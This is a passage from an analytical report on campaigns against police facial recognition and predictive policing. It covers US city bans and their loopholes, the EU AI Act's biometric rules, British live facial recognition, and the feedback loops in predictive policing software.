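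Three large companies also pulled back in June 2020. IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for one year, and in 2021 extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. Congress has still not passed such a law. None of the three companies has to report whether it is keeping its promise, so outsiders would find it hard to check. Police could still buy facial recognition from companies that already specialized in this market, such as Clearview AI, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, which had sold Detroit its system in 2017.

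### How many people the bans cover

The bans cover less than 2% of the American population. The table adds up the 2020 census populations of twenty cities whose bans applied to their police.

| Cities | Residents |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda, Santa Cruz | 1,580,000 |
| Boston, Worcester, Springfield, Cambridge, Somerville, Brookline, Northampton, Easthampton | 1,347,000 |
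| Austin, Portland (Oregon), Minneapolis, Pittsburgh, Madison, Jackson, Portland (Maine) | 2,839,000 |
| Total | 5,766,000 |

The places in the table had 5.766 million residents, about 1.7% of the US population of 331.4 million. The table omits New Orleans, which repealed its ban, and Baltimore, whose 2021 law exempted the police. King County in Washington State banned the technology for its own agencies, including the sheriff, but not for the separate police force of Seattle, its largest city. Counting all 2.27 million people in the county would raise the share to 2.4%.

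Even the 1.7% figure overstates the protection, because the ordinances bind only city employees. State police, county sheriffs and federal agents work in the same cities under other rules. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, the three largest cities, never passed bans on police use.

### Reversals in Virginia and New Orleans

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and lifted the ban in July 2022. The New Orleans council reversed its own ban on 21 July 2022, about a year and a half after adopting it. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) attributed the change in attitude to crime and increased lobbying by developers. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told reporters that "technology is needed to solve these crimes".

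The rise in killings was poor evidence against the ban, because murder had increased across the country, mostly in places that had never restricted facial recognition. Murder also fell in San Francisco and Oakland in 2022, while their bans remained in force.

Supporters of repeal cited individual cases. David Barnes, a New Orleans police sergeant, described a suspected serial rapist whose image the police had obtained during the ban. Detectives identified the man through DNA much later, after he had abducted and raped another victim. If a face search would have found him, the ban did serious harm, but nobody can know whether it would have. In Virginia, supporters of repeal cited an unsolved murder at a cash machine in which the police had photographs of the suspect but little else.

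The New Orleans police offered no broader evidence. At the hearing, an official admitted that he did not know how often the department had used facial recognition before the ban or whether it had led to any arrests or convictions. Council member Lesli Harris, who voted against repeal, told him, "You have no data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works." The department had apparently never kept records of its use of the technology or the results.

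After the city repealed its ban, police had to keep count of their facial recognition requests. Between October 2022 and July 2023 officers made 15 requests, 14 to identify Black men and one to identify a Black woman. One request was cancelled and another refused, which left 13 searches. These produced five possible identities, two of them wrong, and no arrests. The results fell far short of what officials had promised during the emergency, though nine months is too brief a period to prove the tool useless.

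The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge. The Security Industry Association publicised the police's cases and praised the rules that replaced the bans, but fear of crime might have been enough to end the bans anyway. Public support for them was also weak. In a 2022 survey cited by Taliaferro, 46% of American adults thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea and 27% thought it was a bad one. Campaigners had persuaded some of the country's most liberal councils but not most voters, which left the bans vulnerable when crime became the main local issue.

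San Francisco kept its ban, but in September 2022 it allowed police to watch live video from private security cameras during investigations and large public events. Vermont, the only state with a nearly complete ban, added an exception in 2021 for child sex crimes.

### Searches by other agencies

In most of the known workarounds, police ask someone else to run the search. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said, or the wording suggested, that police could still obtain results from other agencies or from businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and software that other government bodies operate. Council member Ricky Burgess told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition," but voted for it under protest.

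A 2020 case in San Francisco showed how easily police can get the results of a face search despite a ban. The city's police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies that the ban did not cover, ran a face search and sent back a name. The police department said that several officers had already recognised the man, and that it would not be able to use such identifications in future.

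Police in San Francisco and Austin continued to seek facial recognition searches by asking other agencies to run them, according to a 2024 Washington Post investigation summarised in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. San Francisco police had asked for at least five searches, none of them successful. Austin police had obtained 13 from the force in Leander, a suburb half an hour away, and some of these led to arrests. Austin officers emailed a colleague in Leander who had a Clearview AI account, and he emailed back the results. Austin's rule forbids city employees to use even information obtained from facial recognition, with some exceptions.

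These numbers are minimums, because they include only requests that left a trace. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said that police were "using it but not saying they are using it". But the numbers are still small compared with Detroit's. That city had fewer residents than San Francisco and no ban, and it recorded 115 search requests in 2020 alone. Unless San Francisco's police concealed the great majority of their searches, the ban probably kept use well below what it would otherwise have been.

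Some bans may have prevented future use of facial recognition without changing what police were already doing. The ACLU's records show that Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had asked the state licence agency for searches before their bans. They show no requests from Northampton, Easthampton, Springfield or Worcester, the other four Massachusetts cities with bans.

Better drafting can close part of the gap. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supports the bans, recommends Berkeley's wording, which forbids city staff from requesting or using information from a face search, no matter who ran it. Oakland lets anyone sue over a violation, and Minneapolis excludes evidence obtained in violation of its ordinance. These provisions give defence lawyers and residents a reason to look for violations, but someone still has to find out that a search took place.

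A ban's wording alone may not stop police from using facial recognition. Northampton's police chief told The Markup that her officers could use results from other agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, replied that the city's ban contains no such exception and forbids spending even staff time on facial recognition.

### Effects on crime

Researchers have tried to measure whether facial recognition reduces crime and whether banning it lets more offenders escape. The most favourable result for the police comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because departments adopted the technology in different years, the paper compares the change in crime after each adoption with the change over the same period in cities that had not yet adopted it. This method, called difference-in-differences,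 removes the effects of fixed differences between cities and of trends they all share. Adoption was followed by lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not widen.

The study's main weakness is that police departments chose when to adopt. A department that buys face-matching software may also be hiring analysts, installing cameras or changing its leadership, and the software's estimated effect would include the effects of those changes. Cities that adopted early had larger reductions, which the study attributes to benefits that grow over time. But early programs were much less accurate, so the early adopters may have been better-run or better-funded departments.

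The scale of use is another reason for caution. Only three of Detroit's 115 requests in 2020 concerned murders, though the city had more than 300 that year. If other departments used the software as sparingly, the searches themselves are unlikely to have reduced homicide much. The software could still deter people who overestimate how often police use it.

Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) found that across 1,136 cities in 2016, police use of facial recognition was associated with a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates. They matched cities on characteristics that predict use of the technology, but data from a single year cannot show whether the gap was already wider before police adopted the software.

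Fewer studies examine the bans themselves. In the conference paper *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found that clearance rates fell significantly after full bans. The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police count as solved, usually because they have arrested and charged someone. Their finding is the most direct evidence that bans have a drawback, and it fits the sergeant's account from New Orleans.

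But most of the bans took effect in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic, the protests and a loss of officers also disrupted police work. Cities that passed bans were often the ones with the largest protests, so they might have solved fewer crimes even without a ban. With only about twenty cities to study, a few unusual ones can determine the result. Kim and Joo also found that the fall was uniform across races and sexes, and argue that this challenges assumptions about biased technology. Their finding doesn't support that argument, because police can count a crime as cleared when they charge the wrong person, so clearance rates can't show who suffers from false matches.

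Taliaferro compared eight Massachusetts cities that passed bans with other towns in the state, using a sample of 293 places, and found no clear effect on most crimes. Reports of property damage rose by about 4.2 a month per 100,000 residents, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. Taliaferro counted this result as significant at the 10% level. However, the study tested twelve categories of crime, and about one in twelve would reach that level by chance. The estimate would also amount to a rise of roughly 40%, which is not believable as the effect of banning a tool that half of these cities had no record of using.

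Nobody has shown that the bans made cities more dangerous, though the studies are too weak to rule out a modest reduction in safety. Police departments could improve the evidence cheaply by recording every search and its result. Detroit reports its searches but told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many have led to an arrest or conviction.

### Rules instead of bans

At least 15 states restrict or regulate police use of facial recognition, BridgeDetroit reports. Virginia's 2022 law is typical of the approach the industry supports. It bars police from using a match alone to justify an arrest or a search warrant, requires supervisors to review requests, and prohibits using the technology for general surveillance. The New Orleans ordinance has similar terms.

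Detroit's experience suggests that the first of these protections is weaker than it sounds. In 2019 the city's police commissioners adopted a policy under which a match could be a lead but not the sole basis for an arrest. In February 2023 officers nonetheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. Police can easily satisfy such a rule with a photo lineup. The software selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same wrong person, and the police then appear to have independent confirmation.

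The 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit addressed that problem. Detroit police may no longer hold a lineup based on a facial recognition match unless they have other reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Searches fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% below the 2023 total. The department attributes the decrease to the new policies, and its explanation is more credible because it still defends the technology.

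Detroit therefore reduced its searches almost as far as a ban would have, while keeping the option for exceptional cases. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU attorney in Michigan, welcomed the decline but said the number "should be zero". A strict rule on lineups may be a better remedy for errors than a ban, since it also protects people when another agency runs the search, but it does not address objections to the government's ability to identify anyone. Detroit adopted its rule only after three wrongful arrests and years of litigation.

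### Milwaukee in 2026

Local campaigns can still win, as one did in Milwaukee. In April 2025 the city's police department proposed giving the company Biometrica 2.5 million booking photographs in exchange for access to its software. The department also admitted that it had been asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for two to three years. The next month, eleven council members wrote to the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, in opposition. That November the ACLU of Wisconsin learned that the department had used other agencies' searches in 18 investigations.

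More than 60 residents attended a meeting of Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission on 5 February 2026. Holmes (2026), in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, describes hours of testimony, much of it about immigration raids in Minnesota. Police leaders disclosed late in the evening, under questioning from a commissioner, that they were still using facial recognition while drafting a policy for it. The department announced a halt the next day.

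The evidence that the campaign caused the decision is unusually strong. The halt came within 24 hours of the meeting, and the department's statement cited what it had heard from the community and the commission. The department still considered the technology useful, so doubts about whether it worked do not explain the halt. The commission could not have ordered the halt, because a state law had removed its authority over police policy. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, by Morales and Gutierrez, credits a year of attendance at meetings by residents and groups that included the ACLU, the Milwaukee Turners (a civic association) and Voces de la Frontera (an immigrants' rights group). The county sheriff dropped her own plans with Biometrica soon afterwards, though her reasons are less clear.

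The result is weaker than the headlines about a ban implied. The department called it a voluntary moratorium that would last until it completed a formal policy, and Norman told the commission that the technology's eventual adoption was almost inevitable. The police union objected to the halt. A chief can withdraw his own directive as quickly as he issued it, whereas San Francisco's police would need a vote of elected supervisors to use the technology. In September the department was still not using facial recognition, but cases built on earlier searches remained in the courts (Blake 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*).

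Similar campaigns have targeted licence plate readers, which record passing cars and let police trace a vehicle's movements. In August 2026, Milwaukee's police accepted new oversight of their plate readers, which the ACLU of Wisconsin (2026) called welcome but insufficient. In October, Tempe became the first city in Arizona to ban the readers. *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras* (De Young, 2026) says the ban followed a swift reaction to events involving the police.

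### Immigration agents and Congress

City bans do not bind the federal government, whose immigration agencies have become the most visible users of facial recognition on American streets. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns the person's details, including whether there is an order to deport them. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that agents have used it on American citizens.

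Minneapolis banned its own police from using facial recognition in February 2021. Early in 2026 the federal government sent thousands of immigration agents to the area. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion article critical of ICE, says the agents used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify throughout the operation. The city put the number of arrests at 4,000 but did not say how many began with a scan. Federal agents scanned residents' faces in the street even though the city's ordinance remained in force.

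ICE also plans to give a second app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, so that officers can check a person's immigration status by comparing their face with hundreds of millions of images. A city's ban should prevent its police from accepting the app. Elsewhere, federal help could spread face scanning to small departments that would never have bought it themselves.

The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would stop federal agencies from using these technologies until Congress explicitly authorised them. After the bill failed once, its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and again in 2023. Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced it in September 2026, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). The 2021 version would also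 have withheld some federal money from state and local governments that used the technologies, which could have affected many more police departments than the city campaigns did.

The other bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act of February 2026, is narrower. It would ban ICE and CBP from acquiring or using facial recognition, require them to delete the data they have collected, and let individuals sue. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) quotes the ACLU's representative, who calls the technology "biased and error-prone", and EFF's, who says it would be harmful even at 100% accuracy. The announcement names no Republican sponsor. To become law, either bill would need the signature of President Trump, who oversees the immigration agencies, or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

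## The European campaign against biometric surveillance

Bans passed by American cities bind only the cities' own staff. European digital-rights groups wanted a single law that would bind police forces, other public bodies and companies in all 27 countries of the European Union (EU). They got a law that forbids police from scanning passers-by for wanted faces, with exceptions that each government can choose to use. In Britain, which has left the EU, campaigners won a court case in 2020, but police use of live facial recognition then grew.

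### Reclaim Your Face and its petition

Twelve civil society groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020, according to EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020). European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organisations, led it. By August 2022 the coalition had 76 member organisations from 20 EU countries, including football supporters' associations, a trade union federation, and groups that defend Roma and gay rights.

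The coalition demanded a ban on what it called biometric mass surveillance. Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future* defines this as the blanket capture of data about people's bodies and behaviour in public places such as parks, stations and shops. The demand covered the police and, unlike San Francisco's ban, companies too. But it concerned indiscriminate or arbitrary use, so it was less clear than San Francisco's ban on whether a detective could search a database for one suspect.

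The campaign relied less on arguments about errors and bias than the American campaigns had. Campaigners argued mainly that people lose the freedom to protest, or to go unnoticed, if cameras can identify them anywhere, and that the technology treats them as "walking barcodes". This harm is hard to measure because nobody counts the people who stay away from a march because they fear being identified.

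In January 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, registered the coalition's petition as a European Citizens' Initiative. If such a petition collects a million signatures, with enough of them in at least seven countries, the Commission has to meet the organisers and respond, and the European Parliament holds a hearing, but the EU doesn't have to pass a law. The Reclaim Your Face website showed 31,284 signatures by the end of February. The petition closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, 8% of the target, and nearly 30,000 of them came from Germany.

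Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) points out that only six of 90 European Citizens' Initiatives had ever reached a million signatures. All six used targeted advertising on social media, which the coalition refused to use because it objects to the tracking involved. Advertising would probably have helped, but the petition needed more than twelve times the signatures it got. Interest in the issue had evidently not spread far beyond people who already followed digital rights.

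Some national campaigns did better. After the local Chaos Computer Club (a hackers' association) complained, the German city of Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would flag unusual behaviour. Serbia and Portugal withdrew bills that would have allowed biometric video surveillance. In 2022 the Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI €20 million. These accounts come from the campaign, but its part in the fines is easy to check because its members filed complaints that led to them.

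### How the ban acquired its exceptions

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates others as "high-risk" and leaves most of the rest alone. To become law, it needed the approval of the directly elected European Parliament and of the Council, where national governments vote. Unlike in the CCW, no single government could block it, but a group of large countries could.

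The Commission wrote the first version of both the ban and its exceptions. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) reports that the draft prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places "in principle". With approval from a judge or another independent body, police could still use it to search for victims of crime and missing children, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious crimes.

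Reclaim Your Face later claimed credit for getting a ban mentioned in the draft, but it probably deserves only a little, because two EU bodies had raised the idea before the campaign launched. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called for a temporary ban in June 2020, and the Commission said in September that it was considering one.

The campaign had more influence on Parliament. In June 2021 more than 175 organisations, researchers and activists called for an outright ban in an open letter, arguing that "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat". The same month, the Supervisor and the board of national data protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising people in public places. In October, Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance. By May 2022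 both members leading Parliament's work on the Act had announced their support for a ban, after campaigners had met key members and delivered a letter from 53 organisations. The regulators' opinion, which carried more legal authority than any petition, may also have persuaded them.

The campaign came closest to its original demand on 14 June 2023, when Parliament adopted its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This version banned live facial recognition in public places without exceptions. It also limited retrospective searches, which use stored images, to serious crimes and required a court's approval for them. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, tried and failed to restore exceptions to the live ban for missing people and terrorist threats.

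National governments had already taken the opposite position in December 2022, when the Council agreed to keep the exceptions for live use and to put national security entirely outside the Act. Governments run police forces and answer to voters after a terrorist attack, so they did not want to give up a tool that might find an attacker or a kidnapped child. They also had a legal argument for excluding national security, since the EU's founding treaty leaves it to each member country. France, which was preparing to host the 2024 Olympics, was among the governments that pressed for this exclusion.

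Negotiators settled the text in December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament gave up the full ban on live biometric surveillance but won tighter conditions. The Commission's draft had allowed police to use it to look for suspects in 32 categories of crime that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Act lists 16 crimes and requires a maximum of at least four years. Parliament also obtained bans on some other uses of AI, including certain forms of crime prediction. Its negotiators could have held out, but with elections due in June 2024, they risked losing the whole Act.

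### What the Act forbids and permits

| Use | What the campaign wanted | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | A ban | Bans it except for three purposes, under a national law and with authorisation |
| Live identification by companies | A ban in public places | Leaves it to data protection law and the rules for high-risk systems |
| Retrospective identification | A ban on indiscriminate use | Permits it as high-risk and forbids untargeted use by police |
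| Building face databases from the internet or camera footage | A ban on mass collection | Bans untargeted scraping, the automated copying of images in bulk |
| Reading emotions from faces or voices | A ban on judging people by their bodies and behaviour | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Systems used only for national security | No special exemption | Leaves them outside the Act |

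The three purposes for live use resemble those in the Commission's draft. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find a person suspected of one of the 16 listed crimes, such as murder or rape.

A country must first pass a law that permits the use. The police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, limit the operation in time and place, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must ask for it within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for.

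Tracol calls these exceptions broad and far-reaching. They leave the law well short of the campaign's demand, because a camera used to find one kidnapper still has to scan everyone who walks past. But the conditions rule out routinely using live cameras to look for anyone on a long list of wanted people, as British police do.

The Act is much weaker on retrospective searches. Police need approval from a judicial or administrative authority to search for a suspect in stored images, but can apply for it up to 48 hours after they start. They don't need approval for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption seems to cover the most common use, in which a detective tries to identify an unknown thief from a picture.

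The national security exclusion covers systems used only for national security, whether by an intelligence agency, a police force or a private contractor. If an organisation also uses such a system to look for shoplifters, the Act applies. A government might misuse the exclusion by describing the surveillance of protesters as national security. Opponents could challenge that in court under human rights law, but only if they learned that the system existed.

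### Practice since February 2025

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the penalties since 2 August 2025. Most high-risk rules, including those on retrospective searches, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules, some until as late as December 2027.

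The ban on live use seems to have changed practice in at least one place. Czech police switched off the face-matching cameras at Prague airport in 2025, after the ban began to apply. A Czech member of Reclaim Your Face had campaigned against those cameras for years. Other governments want to use the ban's exceptions. Sweden's government, for example, has drafted a law that would let police use live facial recognition against serious crime.

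The campaign won its strongest rule against live facial recognition, which few EU police forces used. Retrospective searches, which many forces made every week, remained legal. Tracol reports that police in 16 EU countries already used them, and that four more countries were expected to follow. Austrian police had run 581 searches and identified 83 suspects, about one for every seven searches. In France, a government inspection found that gendarmes investigating damage to public buildings during the 2023 riots had illegally used facial recognition software on photographs of two suspects. The software identified both people in the footage, but further investigation showed that neither had taken part.

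Hungary's treatment of Pride marches showed why the distinction between live and retrospective use matters. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government banned gatherings that show homosexuality or gender transition to minors, a change widely understood to target the annual Budapest Pride march. The law also let police use facial recognition to identify attendees, who faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

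Attending a banned march is a petty offence, far less serious than the 16 crimes on the Act's list, so scanning the marchers live would have been illegal. But if officers took photographs and searched for the faces later, this would be retrospective use under the Act, and the rules for that did not yet apply. Live identification is identification without "significant delay", but the Act does not define how long that is. Hungarian police could search face databases that, according to Tracol, hold 30 million images, about three for every resident.

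Police banned the 2025 march, but Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, held it as a city event. Organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people attended, more than at any earlier Pride (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). The police later said they would not fine the participants. If the government hoped the threat of identification would keep people at home, it failed, though some may have stayed away.

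Hungary's voters removed Orbán in 2026, and that June the new government let the march take place without restrictions (Lavers, 2026, *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march*). Prosecutors also dropped charges against Karácsony for organising the 2025 march. They cited an April ruling by the EU's highest court against an older Hungarian law that restricts what minors may see about homosexuality. The ban on the march had depended on that law. The AI Act played no visible part in these events. The clause that police had used to ban the 2025 march was still in force in June, and Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene that it could be used to justify arbitrary bans in future.

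National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the prohibitions, and they can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each government decides to what extent they may fine public bodies, including its own police. Regulators imposed the Clearview fines under older data protection law, which they know better and which still applies to many uses that the Act permits.

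### Britain after the Bridges case

Ed Bridges, a resident of Cardiff, sued South Wales Police because he believed its live cameras had scanned his face while he was shopping and again at a protest. Liberty, a civil rights group, supported him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, the first ruling of its kind. It found that officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the *watchlist*, the set of faces the software looks for. It also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias.

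But the judges considered the use of facial recognition itself a proportionate interference with privacy. The police could therefore comply by writing clearer policies, and South Wales Police kept using the technology. Tracol cites this continued use as evidence that courts cannot make police obey their rulings on facial recognition. This overstates what Bridges won, because the court never ordered the force to stop permanently.

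British police now use live facial recognition on a large scale, usually from marked vans. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, made 962 arrests from such operations in the year to September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). It also ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, using remotely monitored cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture. The table compares these operations with a rail trial in London and five deployments listed in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

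| Operation | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3,000,000 | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Manchester, five days from 19 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 85,831 | 14 | about 6,100 |
| London rail trial, 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | none made |

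*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match. Results evidently vary widely by place and watchlist. The Manchester watchlists held about 9,000 faces each, and an EU police force could hardly justify a list that long under the Act's three purposes.

Police use of facial recognition is still spreading. Cambridgeshire police scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough in their first operations (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). The Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The UK government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales.

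### The police case for live cameras

Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology" (quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). Live facial recognition cameras find people officers would otherwise struggle to find in a city of nine million. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. Of those arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*.

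Claims about crime as a whole are weaker. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the pilot caused. The police may also have sent more officers to Croydon to act on the alerts, and their presence alone could have deterred some crime.

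False alerts are rare. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten among more than three million faces scanned in London, a rate of 0.0003%. Eight of the ten involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If everyone scanned was equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten involving Black people would be about one in 18 if half of those scanned were Black, and about one in 300 if a third were.

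Because of the cameras, officers also stop people they have no reason to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching the conditions imposed on them. Many people will think those arrests justify the other 79 stops, but the same method would work just as well with a watchlist of protesters. Critics want Parliament to decide, before the cameras become permanent, who may be put on such lists.

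### The government's proposed law

Big Brother Watch, the British group most active against live facial recognition, has urged the Metropolitan Police to stop using the cameras until Parliament passes a law on them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The group complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation.

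The government agreed to legislate on police facial recognition but not to stop its use. When it opened a consultation in December 2025, ministers said they wanted police to use the technology "at significantly greater scale". In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a law that would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. Forces would have to use technology that had passed independent tests for bias, and follow a statutory code of practice. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. Shops and other businesses would get their own code.

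These plans would address the objection on which Bridges won, that no clear law governs the cameras. They would not satisfy anyone who objects to scanning crowds at all, and a clear legal basis would make the next court challenge harder. Campaigners who argue that a use lacks proper rules risk getting those rules and seeing the use expand. Big Brother Watch could reasonably answer that the police were expanding their use of the cameras anyway, so limits that a court can enforce are better than none.

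It is still unclear how strict the limits will be. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans on 17 November in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

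## Predictive policing

American police gave up predictive policing software more readily than facial recognition, partly because many officers had found little use for it. Campaigners had made the software controversial, but its weak results gave police chiefs a separate reason to drop it. Santa Cruz, California, banned it in 2020, about three years after the city's police had stopped using it.

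Predictive policing takes two forms. Place-based systems forecast where crime will happen. The best known is PredPol, created by the mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham. It marked boxes about 150 metres (500 feet) wide on a map, and officers were supposed to visit them when they had time. Person-based systems rank people by their estimated risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. Chicago police kept such a list for shootings. An evaluation of an early version found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

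Police who act on a bad place-based forecast send a patrol car to a street for no reason, while officers who act on a bad person-based forecast become suspicious of a particular person over something he has not done.

PredPol's model came from the study of earthquakes. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake is followed by aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

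Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in one box at time t, and μ is the box's long-run rate. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each raises the expected rate, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. Each crime sets off an average of θ further crimes, so if θ is 0.1, ten burglaries lead to one more. The model used only the type, place and time of past crimes, with no information about residents.

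### The feedback loop

Campaigners' main technical argument was that such software learns from the police's own habits. Suppose two districts, Eastside and Westside, have the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled Eastside more heavily, so their database holds 60 incidents from Eastside and 40 from Westside. The department now sends 100 patrols a month, and in either district one patrol in ten comes across an incident. The table shows the database after ten months under three ways of dividing the patrols.

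| How the department divides patrols | Eastside incidents | Westside incidents | Eastside's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| In proportion to the records | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Equal patrols find five incidents a month in each district, and the old imbalance slowly fades. When patrols follow the records, they find six incidents a month in Eastside and four in Westside. The new data seem to confirm that Eastside has 50% more crime than Westside, although the only difference is where the officers went. Under the third rule, Eastside's share keeps rising towards 100%.

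*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically what happens when patrols are assigned at random in proportion to recorded crime. If two districts have equal crime, the split of patrols eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck, but not on the crime rate. If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of patrols grows until it receives all of them. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. If patrols are split equally, 52.4% of the incidents they find will be in the second district. If the department then sends 52.4% of patrols there, that district's share of incidents found will rise to 54.8%, and so on.

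Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the same model, if two districts have equal crime, any steady flow of accurate reports eventually removes the false difference between them. If crime is unequal, the district with more crime still gets too many patrols. Ensign and colleagues applied the model to the two districts of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 57% of patrols to the first. When the simulation learned only from what patrols found, it sent every patrol there. With equal weight on residents' reports, the model's formula gives about 60%.

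The researchers also proposed discarding some of the incidents that patrols find, especially in the districts they visit most. In the Eastside example, the department would keep 40% of the six incidents from Eastside and 60% of the four from Westside. That leaves 2.4 from each, which is correct because the two districts have equal crime. This fix assumes that officers and residents record crime accurately, and they often don't.

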